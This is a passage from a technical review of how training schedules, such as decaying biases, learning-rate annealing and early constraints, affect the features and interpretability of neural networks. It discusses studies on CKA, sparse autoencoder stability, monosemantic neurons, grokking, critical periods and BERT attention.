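- With too few inputs for the number of neurons, the standard estimate tends towards 1 even for random, unrelated activations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version that avoids this.

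*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) shows why a CKA score needs a seed baseline. Mutlu trained pairs of small networks from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their activations still differed, with a mean distance of 0.139, measured as one minus the average CKA of two layers. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the distance was 0.190 after 50,000 shared steps.

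The difference clearly lasts, but Mutlu reports no baseline pairs of networks that shared a history and differed only by chance. Given the results of Kwok and colleagues, a pair that differed in one starting weight might also have scored well above zero, so it is unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from the order of the digits. Mutlu also trained new linear classifiers on the frozen activations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, these did almost equally well on both networks, so the two networks may contain the same information, arranged differently.

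Mutlu's follow-up on activation functions also shows how having few seeds limits a significance test. Replacing the activation function lowered the score in all five pairs, by 0.040 on average, but a standard rank test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can give for five pairs. Six pairs in agreement would have given 0.03.

### Matching individual features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets closer to the features themselves. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, and the usual measure of similarity between two directions u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

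cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

Two features from different dictionaries are mutual nearest neighbours if each is more similar to the other than to any other feature in that dictionary. The experimenter counts them as a match if their cosine similarity also exceeds a threshold, often 0.7. Without the mutual condition, many features in one dictionary could match the same feature in the other.

Feature directions are comparable only when both SAEs are trained on the same network, because neuron 12 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another. To compare networks trained under different schedules, the experimenter can run both on the same text, list how strongly each feature responds at each position, and take the cosine between the lists for features from the two networks.

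SAEs are themselves unstable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the SAEs' random starting weights. They paired features one-to-one to maximise average similarity, and counted a pair as shared only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

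Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed this up with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to that. About half reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of runs. Training the SAEs on more data reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

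These unstable features matter less than one might expect from how many there are. Removing them barely affected the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions, and many responded only to word fragments or punctuation. Although the individual features did not recur across runs, together they covered much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often divide a shared region along different axes, but don't claim this explains every unstable feature.

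The agreement also depends on the SAE's dictionary size and how it enforces sparsity. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features matched across seeds with a dictionary of 512, 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% for a dictionary of 15. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, compared with about 10% for SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features. But at similar sparsity, the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance in activations (83% versus 89%).

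Suppose 55% of features match between a gradually annealed network and an abruptly constrained one. If two SAEs trained on a single network also matched at 55%, this would not be evidence that the schedule had an effect. Each network needs at least two SAEs so that the experimenter can separate variation between SAEs from variation between networks.

Plausible descriptions of the features can't replace this check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatically written explanations of the features could still score highly, even though the model had learned nothing. The share of stable features, however, fell sharply.

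### Circuit size at matched loss

For a chosen task, let |C| be the number of nodes or connections in a circuit C and L(C) its loss on the task. The size of the circuit at a target loss τ is

S(τ) = min { |C| : L(C) ≤ τ }.

The performance target must be the same for every network, because a circuit that is allowed to perform worse can usually be smaller. Nobody can check every possible circuit, so the measured size is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, and it depends on the search method. Faithfulness has to be tested separately.

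The full networks should also have equal loss. If the abrupt schedule produces a worse model, its circuits may be small because the model has learned less. In that case, the experimenter can repeat the comparison at several final constraint strengths, plot circuit size against the full network's loss for each schedule, and compare the two curves at the same loss.

### A model case: grokking and steady learning

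In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) asked whether such networks differ from ones that learn steadily. They changed only the scale of the starting weights. Large weights led to grokking and small ones to steady learning. This changes the path of training but not the final objective, although it is not a schedule. They used five or ten random seeds per setting.

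One task was to classify 16 × 16 grids of up and down spins from the Ising model of magnetism as ordered or disordered. A network could use the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins are opposite, or its magnetisation, the sum of the spins. The other task was to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks usually solve this by representing numbers as waves of several frequencies.

To test which features the networks had learned, Manning-Coe and colleagues compared neurons with these known quantities. On the Ising task, final-layer neurons tracked the energy almost perfectly after both kinds of training, although three of the grokking seeds deviated towards magnetisation. For modular addition, they measured how far each neuron k specialised in one frequency, using the inverse participation ratio:

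IPR(k) = Σ W⁴ / (Σ W²)².

The sums run over the strengths W of the waves in the neuron's weights. The ratio is 1 for a single wave, ½ for an equal sine and cosine of one frequency, and about 0.01 for an even spread over 113 waves. The mean ratio was 0.43 for grokking and 0.53 for steady learning. They concluded that the features were the same.

Manning-Coe and colleagues separately tested how efficiently the networks encoded those features. They removed a growing fraction of the smallest weights in each layer and measured a, the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction removed. They defined compressibility as 1/(1 − a), so a network that kept perfect accuracy until 80% of its weights were gone, then failed completely, would score 5. In modular addition, steadily trained networks were more compressible when their starting weights were smaller, while grokked networks showed no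 such trend. In the most extreme case, removing 95% of a steadily trained network's weights reduced its accuracy by 5%, which the researchers describe as 25-fold compression, five times what grokking achieved.

The "25 times" figure comes from runs with ten times the usual weight decay. In those runs the mean IPR fell by nearly a factor of ten, so the wave features had almost broken down, and "the same features" and "25 times" describe different networks. Weight decay is also part of the final objective, so comparing these runs with the usual setting does not isolate the effect of the route. That effect can be isolated by comparing the high-decay runs with each other, where lowering the starting scale from 2 to 1 cut the share of weights needed for 95% accuracy from about 32% to 5%.

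The effect is also narrow. It disappeared from modular addition when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and it never appeared on the Ising task. At the usual weight decay, the more compressible networks had higher training loss, so part of the gain may come from a worse fit. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, adds handwritten digit recognition as a third task and again reports the same features, encoded with efficiencies that differed by up to a factor of ten.

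An experiment on schedules therefore needs separate tests for which features a network has and how it encodes them. Matching SAE features, or comparing neurons with known quantities, can test which features are present, while circuit size and the IPR can test the encoding. A schedule could make a network much easier to inspect by changing only the encoding, but compressibility alone is a poor guide to whether it has done so. Even at the usual weight decay, the most compressible networks on modular addition needed fewer weights, but their neurons were less specialised in a single frequency and therefore harder to interpret.

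## Choosing among solutions of equal loss with a decaying bias or a learning rate

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) gives the clearest small demonstration that training can reach the same loss with very different neurons. The work is four years old and the network is tiny, but the researchers chose the features themselves, so they could count how many each neuron responded to.

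### A network with known features

Each input begins as a list f of 512 numbers, one per feature. Each number has probability ε of taking a random value between 0 and 1, and is otherwise zero. In most experiments ε is 1/64, so about eight features are present at a time. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list into 64 numbers, x = Pf, and the network must recover the original 512. Because the features overlap in x, each one present also produces faint false signals of others, called interference.

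The network has two layers:

h = ReLU(L₁x + b), y = L₂h.

L₁ and L₂ are weight matrices, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The bias b adds a constant to each neuron's input, so a neuron with a negative bias outputs zero unless the rest of its input is large enough to offset the bias. There are usually 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, which is enough for each feature to have its own.

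To score neuron i, Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature on its own at full strength and recorded the neuron's response hᵢ(Fⱼ) to each feature j. The score is

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ))),

where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to five scores 0.2. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, which is strict: a response of 1 to one feature and 0.01 to another gives only 0.990.

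The first experiment varied only the learning rate. All the runs reached essentially the same loss, but those with higher rates ended with more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many neurons fired for a large fraction of the features. Every batch of training data was new, so runs with equal losses did not differ in overfitting.

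According to one figure caption, the loss is slightly lower at higher learning rates. If so, noise may explain part of the result, since a higher learning rate adds noise, which makes training more likely to end in the deeper of two basins.

The difference also affected whether people could understand the networks. Jermyn and colleagues worked out the algorithm used by the most monosemantic ones. Each monosemantic neuron filters out weak signals of its feature, which are probably interference, and passes on strong ones. A second neuron for the same feature lets the network estimate the feature's strength more accurately. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how the most polysemantic networks operate, even though they knew every feature in advance.

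### A bias that fades during training

The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. This suggested that starting every bias near −1 and letting it decay could produce monosemantic neurons at any learning rate.

At the start, no neuron fires on any input. A ReLU neuron that never fires gets no gradient, so ordinary training can't make it fire. Jermyn and colleagues therefore applied weight decay only to the biases, which shrinks each bias slightly towards zero at every step. Neurons begin to fire as their biases shrink, and from then on the gradient updates them. Weight decay stops for the last half of training, so the final objective is the same as in an ordinary run.

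This is a releasing schedule, and it worked on the recovery task. Even runs with very low learning rates ended with mostly monosemantic solutions, at about the same loss as before. A likely reason is that a neuron with a strongly negative bias responds only to the feature that activates it most strongly, and then specialises in that feature before others can activate it.

The starting bias has to be negative enough to silence the neurons. At the start of training, a neuron's typical input is about √ε in size, because contributions of random sign add up as the square root of their number. The threshold for the starting bias is therefore about −√ε, which is −0.125 at ε = 1/64, so −1 is well beyond it. Across five feature frequencies from 1/16 to 1/256, starting biases below −√ε made 30–50% of the neurons monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. The number of monosemantic neurons dropped rapidly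 as the starting bias rose above that threshold.

A strong enough starting bias can still fail to produce monosemantic neurons if it decays too fast. In a harder task, the network received P(f₁ − f₂) and had to output the absolute value of each entry of f₁ − f₂. Several runs with biases that started at −1 ended up largely polysemantic, and slower weight decay fixed this. Jermyn and colleagues think that the harder task takes longer to learn, so with fast decay the biases left the useful range before the neurons had specialised. If decay removes a fixed fraction of the bias per step, cutting the rate to a tenth keeps the bias in any given range for ten times as long. The same problem appeared on the original task when features were very rare, because the network saw each one less often.

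The runs on the absolute-value task are the clearest evidence that the schedule itself matters, because they had the same starting bias, learning rate and final objective, and differed only in how fast the bias decayed. However, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss on this task, so the solutions were not equally good. The paper also does not report how results varied across seeds for any of its comparisons, although the trend recurs across many settings.

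A more usual way to encourage monosemantic neurons is an L1 penalty on their activations. The bias schedule produced about as many monosemantic neurons as the best L1 penalty the researchers tried, at a similar or slightly lower task loss. An L1 penalty that stays on changes which solutions are best, whereas the bias schedule changes which of the existing solutions a run reaches. Too weak a penalty or too fast a decay leaves polysemantic neurons, while too strong a penalty harms performance and too slow a decay makes training long. Jermyn and colleagues suggested penalising departures from a negative bias instead, which would make the result depend less on timing. This also increased the number of monosemantic neurons in early trials, but it changes the final objective.

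The schedule's effect on loss depended on network size. With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks that started at −1 had slightly higher loss than those that started at zero. Above 512, when each feature could have its own neuron, they had slightly lower loss. Monosemantic neurons began to disappear when the average input contained 16 features, a quarter of the number of input dimensions (64), and almost none remained at about 128 features.

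Even the best networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons, with slightly more neurons than there were input dimensions (65 neurons for 64 dimensions, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128). Together these neurons slightly raise every output in proportion to its input. The group therefore has a simple meaning even though no single neuron in it does, so counting monosemantic neurons can understate how much of a network people can explain.

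### Whether the solutions lie in separate basins

Jermyn and colleagues inferred that the monosemantic and polysemantic solutions lie in separate basins. They argued that if a path of equal loss joined the solutions, training should have drifted along it after the loss levelled off, and the number of monosemantic neurons should have kept changing. They said they were only "(weakly)" inclined to believe this.

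That caution seems right, because every run lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. Late in training, the weights may have moved too slowly to drift far even along a path of constant loss. In some runs with features much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons did keep rising after the loss levelled off. The researchers suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the loss. That is plausible, but it means that we can't reliably infer a connecting path from a changing count or a barrier from a stable one.

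Nobody measured the loss between the solutions, which would be a more direct test. An experimenter could renumber one network's neurons to match the other's, then look for a loss barrier on the line between their weights. A practical alternative is to keep training the monosemantic network at a constant learning rate. If its neurons stay monosemantic for the full intended length of training, a designer can rely on the schedule whether or not there is a barrier.

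Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, measured barriers between image classifiers. They trained each network at one fixed learning rate, then finished training copies of it at different, smaller rates. If the first rate was slightly too high for training to converge, the finished copies were all accurate and had almost no barrier between them. The first stage had apparently reached a basin, and the second only moved the copies to the bottom of it. If the first rate was much higher, the copies ended in different places, separated by barriers in the training error.

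The learning rate in the first stage also affected which input features the networks used. In an artificial task, each input had 16 features, any one of which was enough to give the right answer. Networks that started at low rates used all of them about equally but none reliably. Those that started just above the convergence threshold concentrated on a few, and still did after the second stage. Networks that started at much higher rates could no longer extract any feature well. On photographs, networks with the best starting rates relied mainly on detail that was neither very fine nor very coarse.

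These results concern features, and a network that uses fewer features does not necessarily have monosemantic neurons. All 16 features were equally useful, so a network that ignored most of them discarded good information. The peak is also a reason not to simply raise the learning rate. In the toy network, higher rates gave more monosemantic neurons over the range tested, but Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that the effect reverses. When the starting rate was too high, they could recover much of the lost accuracy by lowering the rate gradually through the good range instead of dropping it at once.

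### Polysemantic neurons that arise by chance

The toy network had a neuron available for every feature, yet ordinary training at low learning rates still produced polysemantic neurons. One possible cause is chance in the starting weights. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an early report of the work by Lecomte et al., estimates how often this happens.

Suppose a network has n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n. Random starting weights slightly favor one neuron for each feature. Two features have a 1/m chance of sharing a favored neuron, and there are about n²/2 pairs of features, so about n²/(2m) pairs share one.

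An L1 penalty on the activations then makes these preferences permanent. The pull towards representing a feature is proportional to the weight, while the penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength. Weights above some threshold therefore grow and smaller ones shrink until a single neuron represents the feature.

If two colliding features have weights of the same sign, they interfere, and only the larger remains on the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature can use the neuron's positive values and the other its negative values, as in the smallest example of superposition, so nothing separates them. Half of all collisions involve opposite signs, which leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons for n features and m neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. Experiments over this range of sizes agreed with the formula fairly well.

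The estimate depends on two properties of the model. Its features never appear together, so they can share a neuron without increasing the loss. Its hidden neurons can also take negative values, so one neuron can carry two features with opposite signs, which the ReLU neurons of Jermyn and colleagues cannot do. This difference may be why an L1 penalty produced monosemantic neurons in one toy network and polysemantic ones in the other. A designer should therefore check whether hidden activations can be negative before assuming that an early sparsity penalty will separate features.

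The published version by Lecomte et al. adds noise in the neurons as a second cause of polysemantic neurons, and calls for measuring how much performance a network must give up to avoid them. Shi and colleagues accept that the mechanism is established in simplified settings and appears in trained models. The cause of a polysemantic neuron matters for schedules because a different training path might keep features from sharing a neuron by accident, but it can't create space that the network doesn't have.

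Extra neurons can also prevent collisions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study of sparse autoencoders, proves that with at least n² neurons, every one of n features is very likely to start with a neuron focused on it alone. For 512 features, that means 262,144 neurons, whereas the bias schedule worked with 1,024. The guarantee may require far more neurons than training needs, and it covers a different kind of network, but the gap suggests that steering training can prevent collisions with many fewer neurons than adding width would take.

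*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), another follow-up, warns that a neuron in a language model may seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs merely share a word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may only be detecting the word. Researchers who count polysemantic neurons to compare schedules should test such neurons with different words for the same concepts, or they could mistake a change in word detectors for a change in polysemantic neurons.

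### Learning rates and the order in which a network learns patterns

Engineers already use an annealing schedule for almost every large network when they lower the learning rate during training. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) proved that this schedule can change what a network learns from each example.

Their artificial data contain two kinds of pattern. The first is simple but noisy. A straight boundary separates its classes, but finding that boundary takes many examples. The second has only a few distinct forms, which a network can memorise quickly, but no straight boundary separates its classes. In their informal version, 20% of examples contain only the simple pattern, 20% only the memorisable one and 60% both.

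With a small learning rate, the network memorises the second pattern first. It then gets the mixed examples right, so they produce almost no gradient, and it learns the simple pattern only from the remaining 20%. A large learning rate makes the weights too noisy for the precise arrangement that memorising requires, so the network learns the simple pattern from all 80% of the examples that contain it. Once the rate drops, it memorises the second pattern too, and the smaller steps barely disturb what it has learned. Both networks fit the training data, but the one that started at a small rate makes more errors on new examples of the simple pattern.

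Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a memorisable 7 × 7 pixel patch to 80% of the images, and a fifth of those images contained only the patch. A network trained at a small learning rate learned the patch almost at once. Its accuracy on photographs without a patch was 70%, compared with about 83% for a similar network trained on the original images. A network that started at a large rate did not learn the patch until the rate dropped.

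Noise could replace the large learning rate. When the researchers kept the learning rate small but added noise before each layer's activation function, and reduced the noise later, the network again ignored the patch at first. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the same method raised the accuracy of a network with a small learning rate by 4.72%. A designer can therefore anneal noise separately from the learning rate, which may help when a large rate would make training unstable.

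The experiments measured accuracy and did not examine neurons, so they are evidence about generalisation. They show that the schedule can determine how well a network learns a given property of its input, but a network could learn the simple pattern well and still spread it over hundreds of polysemantic neurons.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, came closer to examining individual neurons. In one of their tasks, each image shows two digits. The dimmer digit determines the label, but the brighter one also matches the label in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained at higher learning rates relied more on the dimmer digit. They also had sparser activations and lost less accuracy when the researchers removed neurons.

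Their neurons were also more class-selective, meaning that each responded more strongly to one class than to the rest. Class selectivity is related to monosemanticity but is not the same. A neuron that detects wheels has a single meaning but would score poorly for class selectivity if it fired on both cars and trucks. The main comparison was between learning rates rather than ways of lowering them, so it offers little guidance on the shape of a schedule.

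The two studies differ on which patterns a large learning rate favours. In Li and colleagues' theory, it favours the simpler pattern, while Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained with a large rate relied more on the harder digit. But in both, a large rate reduced reliance on a shortcut that would have left the network with less to learn from many of its examples. Designers should probably check which shortcuts their data contain rather than assume that a high rate always favours simple features.

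### Large steps and sparse activations

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) held the large learning rate fixed and varied how long it lasted. They used no weight decay or other explicit penalty, so every schedule had the same final objective. This makes their work the best test of a learning-rate schedule in larger networks.

When the learning rate is large, the weights bounce from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, and the loss stops falling, but the network keeps changing. The random part of each step grows with the remaining error, so the noise stays strong while the loss is high. This noise tends to shrink any part of the network that isn't needed to fit the data. In a ReLU network, it should favour neurons that fire on few training examples. When the learning rate drops, the network fits the data with the parts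 that remain.

The simplest case is a model whose prediction is Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, with 200 inputs, only 20 of which matter. Its effective weights are the products uᵢvᵢ. In runs that lowered the learning rate after 10%, 30% or 50% of training, later drops left fewer nonzero products. When every step used the whole data set, and so had no random noise, the model generally missed the sparsest solution even with large steps.

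For larger networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the average fraction of neurons in a layer that were active on an input, counting neurons as one if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95. Near the output of a deep image classifier, this fraction was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. It fell gradually during the large-step phase. In a smaller three-layer network, all the schedules reached the same training loss, but those with longer large-step phases gave sparser activations and better predictions on new data.

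These results show that the timing of a learning-rate drop can change internal features without any sparsity penalty. But the measure only counts active neurons, so it doesn't show what each one responds to. A neuron that fires on one image in 100 might still respond to both cats and cars. The classifiers also differed in accuracy. In the basic setting on a data set with 100 classes, the test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. The researchers left open whether the sparser activations caused the better accuracy on natural images.

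*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) found a similar trend in much simpler networks, which take a single number as input. It plotted each neuron's contribution to the network. At higher learning rates, there were fewer distinct contributions, and many neurons did the same thing on the training data. Such duplicates may be easy to understand, but they make a circuit larger unless the experimenter merges them.

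### Decay schedules in language models

Recent work on language models mostly measures loss or the overall geometry of weights and activations rather than individual features. Much of it concerns the warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises, stays constant for most of training and then falls.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a common picture of this schedule, in which the loss landscape is a river valley. At a high constant learning rate, the weights bounce between the valley walls while moving downstream. The loss barely shows this progress until the rate falls and the weights sink to the river. If the picture is right, the long constant phase has the most influence on where the network ends up, as in the image classifiers of Sadrtdinov and colleagues. The evidence for this picture comes from loss curves, so the idea that the features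 are settled in the same phase remains a guess.

Lowering the learning rate measurably changes the weights. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) tracked the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. In GPT-2 Small, they fluctuated around a steady level while the rate was constant. After each tenfold drop in the rate, they settled into a new, less noisy pattern, and the loss fell further. The paper interprets this as the model resolving "finer-grained features", but singular values don't identify features, so the interpretation needs a separate test.

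Changes in training data can make such a test misleading. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that engineers typically switch to higher-quality data when the decay phase begins, so new features that appear during that phase may come from the data. An experimenter should continue training two copies of the model on the new data, one at the constant rate and one with a decaying rate.

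*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that the activations of two model families quickly collapsed onto a few dominant directions at the start of training, while the learning rate was rising. The activations later spread out and then contracted again, although the loss fell almost steadily throughout. The first collapse coincided with both the rise in the learning rate and the start of learning, so only runs with different warmups could separate their effects.

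In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models, varying the final learning rate (0, 1% or 10% of its peak) along with other settings. They measured the effective rank of the matrix that turns a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. It is 2 when the matrix uses two directions equally strongly, and near 1 when one direction dominates.

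Some models with nearly equal loss differed twofold in effective rank, which fits the idea that models with the same loss can have different internal arrangements. But batch size and weight decay affected effective rank particularly strongly, so these differences are not evidence that the decay schedule matters. Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that such measures mainly reflect training choices and should be compared only between models with matched settings. A higher effective rank also does not make a matrix easier to interpret.

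A schedule's exact shape seems to affect the loss less than its overall level does. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) compared families of schedules and found that the base learning rate predicted success better than the choice of family, except that constant schedules always did worse. If several decaying schedules reach about the same loss, a designer can choose among them based on the features they produce.

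Whether such a choice has a lasting effect depends on what follows it. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) derives how fast an early difference fades once two runs follow the same schedule. Let Δm be the expected difference between the runs in alignment, the quantity that the theory tracks. After a shared late stage, the remaining difference is

Δm(end) = exp(−b ∫ η² dk) · Δm(start of the shared stage),

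where η is the learning rate, k counts steps and b is the curvature of the loss. If b ∫ η² dk is 3, only 5% of the difference survives. Halving the learning rate over the same number of steps reduces the exponent to 0.75, and 47% survives. An early intervention should therefore last longer if the learning rate is low afterwards, which agrees with the prediction from the double well.

The formula assumes constant curvature, so it describes differences that fade within one basin, not differences between basins. It also concerns alignment and loss and does not bear directly on features. Differences in activations can last longer. Mutlu trained digit classifiers on the same classes in different orders, and they were no more alike after 50,000 shared steps at a constant learning rate than after 10,000.

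## Choosing when a constraint starts and stops

How long an early difference lasts also depends on what the network was learning when the difference arose. Several experiments apply the same constraint at different points in training, and in most of them it has a lasting effect early on and little or none later.

### Critical learning periods

Covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life permanently damages its sight in that eye, while covering it later does much less harm. Biologists call this early window a critical period. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for critical periods in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For the first few epochs (passes through the training data), they blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained every network on sharp images for another 160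 epochs, so all had the same amount of normal training.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40–60 epochs, the network never recovered. Its final error was up to three times that of a network that had seen only sharp images. The researchers also tried blurring the images for just 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. This did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or no harm when it began later.

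Some disruptions had no lasting effect, whenever they occurred. Networks recovered quickly from training on upside-down images or shuffled class labels. Replacing every image with random noise did less damage than blurring, even though noise contains no information about the images. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred ones that images have no fine detail.

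The blur also changed the networks internally. Achille and colleagues estimated how much the output depended on the weights in each layer. Networks trained on sharp images relied mostly on their middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, networks relied more on their top layers, and they continued to do so once the images were sharp. These networks were also less accurate, so their different features were not an equally good solution.

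### Regularisation that matters only early

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and varied when weight decay was on. The test error was about 5% with weight decay throughout and about 7% when weight decay began at epoch 50, although both runs finished with the same objective. When weight decay stopped after 100 epochs, the error was still about 5%.

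They also applied weight decay in only one 50-epoch window per run. Accuracy was 1.92 percentage points higher than without weight decay when the window began at epoch 0, 1.39 points higher when it began at epoch 25, and 0.24 points higher when it began at epoch 50.

The learning rate probably explains part of this pattern. It fell by 3% per epoch, and each step of weight decay shrinks a weight by an amount proportional to the learning rate. The same setting therefore had about 4.6 times as much total shrinking effect in the first 50 epochs as in the next 50. The learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because late weight decay still changed the size of the weights noticeably without improving accuracy, and Achille and colleagues found a critical period for blur at a constant learning rate. Golatkar and colleagues also tried a constant rate, but the result was inconclusive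 because the networks did not reach normal accuracy. Comparisons of early and late windows should use the same total learning rate in each, not just the same number of epochs.

The best time to apply a constraint also depends on the constraint. Weight decay must come early, but data augmentation (here, random cropping and flipping of the training images) had about the same effect whenever it was applied.

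### Why a late constraint may change nothing

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse. A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinear step in between. Their network adds the outputs of two such pathways, A and B, which receive the same input.

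In this model, a feature is one independent pattern that links inputs to outputs. Let S be the strength that the feature should have, and let K_A and K_B be the contributions of the two pathways. If each pathway has D layers that start with equally small weights, the equations simplify to

dK_A/dt = D · K_A^(2 − 2/D) · (S − K_A − K_B),

and the same with A and B exchanged.

The last factor is the remaining error, which is zero once the two contributions add up to S. Both pathways then stop changing, so temporarily blocking one of them has no effect. Before that point, a pathway grows faster the larger it is, so a small head start can decide the outcome.

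Suppose S is 10, both contributions start at 0.01, and an experimenter blocks pathway B until A reaches 0.1. A ends up with 91% of the feature with two layers and 99.8% with four. If the experimenter waits until both contributions have reached 5, the same block changes nothing. The total is 10 in every case, so the loss is identical and only the split between A and B differs.

Kleinman and colleagues checked this by training a four-layer version on several features and blocking pathway B for 150 epochs. When the block began at epoch 0, pathway A learned every feature. When it began at epoch 400, it affected only the four weakest features, because the network learns strong features first and had already learned the others. A block that began at epoch 750 had a negligible effect. On this account, each feature has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned that feature.

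In their second model, whether earlier training had a lasting effect depended on the amount of data. A deep linear network had to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 matrix after first training on a more complicated one. Long training on the first matrix permanently harmed performance on the second when 2,000 entries were known, but the network recovered completely when 4,000 were known. More data left fewer ways to fit the known entries, so the starting point had less influence on the solution.

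*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out that the two-pathway result depends on a defect deliberately introduced in one half of the network, which the other half compensates for. A sparsity penalty that applies equally to every neuron might not create this imbalance. The theory seems most relevant to constraints that hold back one solution while leaving a competing one free to develop.

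### Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested a constraint of this kind on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. One might link verbs to their objects, and another might link nouns to their adjectives. These heads are fairly easy to inspect because their attention patterns match relations that linguists already describe.

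To measure this structure, Chen and colleagues took the best attention head for each grammatical relation and counted how often it attended most strongly to the grammatically linked word. In ordinary training, this score jumped within a short window, while the loss was dropping steeply. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, began to climb soon afterwards.

They then added a term to the loss:

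L = L_words + λ · Σ γ(i, j).

The training loss adds a term to L_words, the usual loss for predicting hidden words. This term is λ times the sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs of words i and j, where γ is the largest attention weight that any head places from i to j, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ suppresses grammatical attention, and a negative one promotes it. The experiments used 12-layer models trained on Wikipedia and books, with three random seeds per setting. Some models kept the term throughout, while others began with λ = 0.001 and switched to λ = 0 at a chosen step.

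| Treatment | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar accuracy at 100,000 steps | Grammar accuracy at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Promotion throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppression throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppression until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

Permanent suppression harmed both loss and grammar, which suggests that the heads, or something closely tied to them, are useful. But permanent promotion gave the worst loss of all, so a designer can't expect a good model just from rewarding readable attention. These two treatments also change the final objective. Comparing ordinary training with suppression until step 3,000 isolates the effect of the schedule, because both end with λ = 0.

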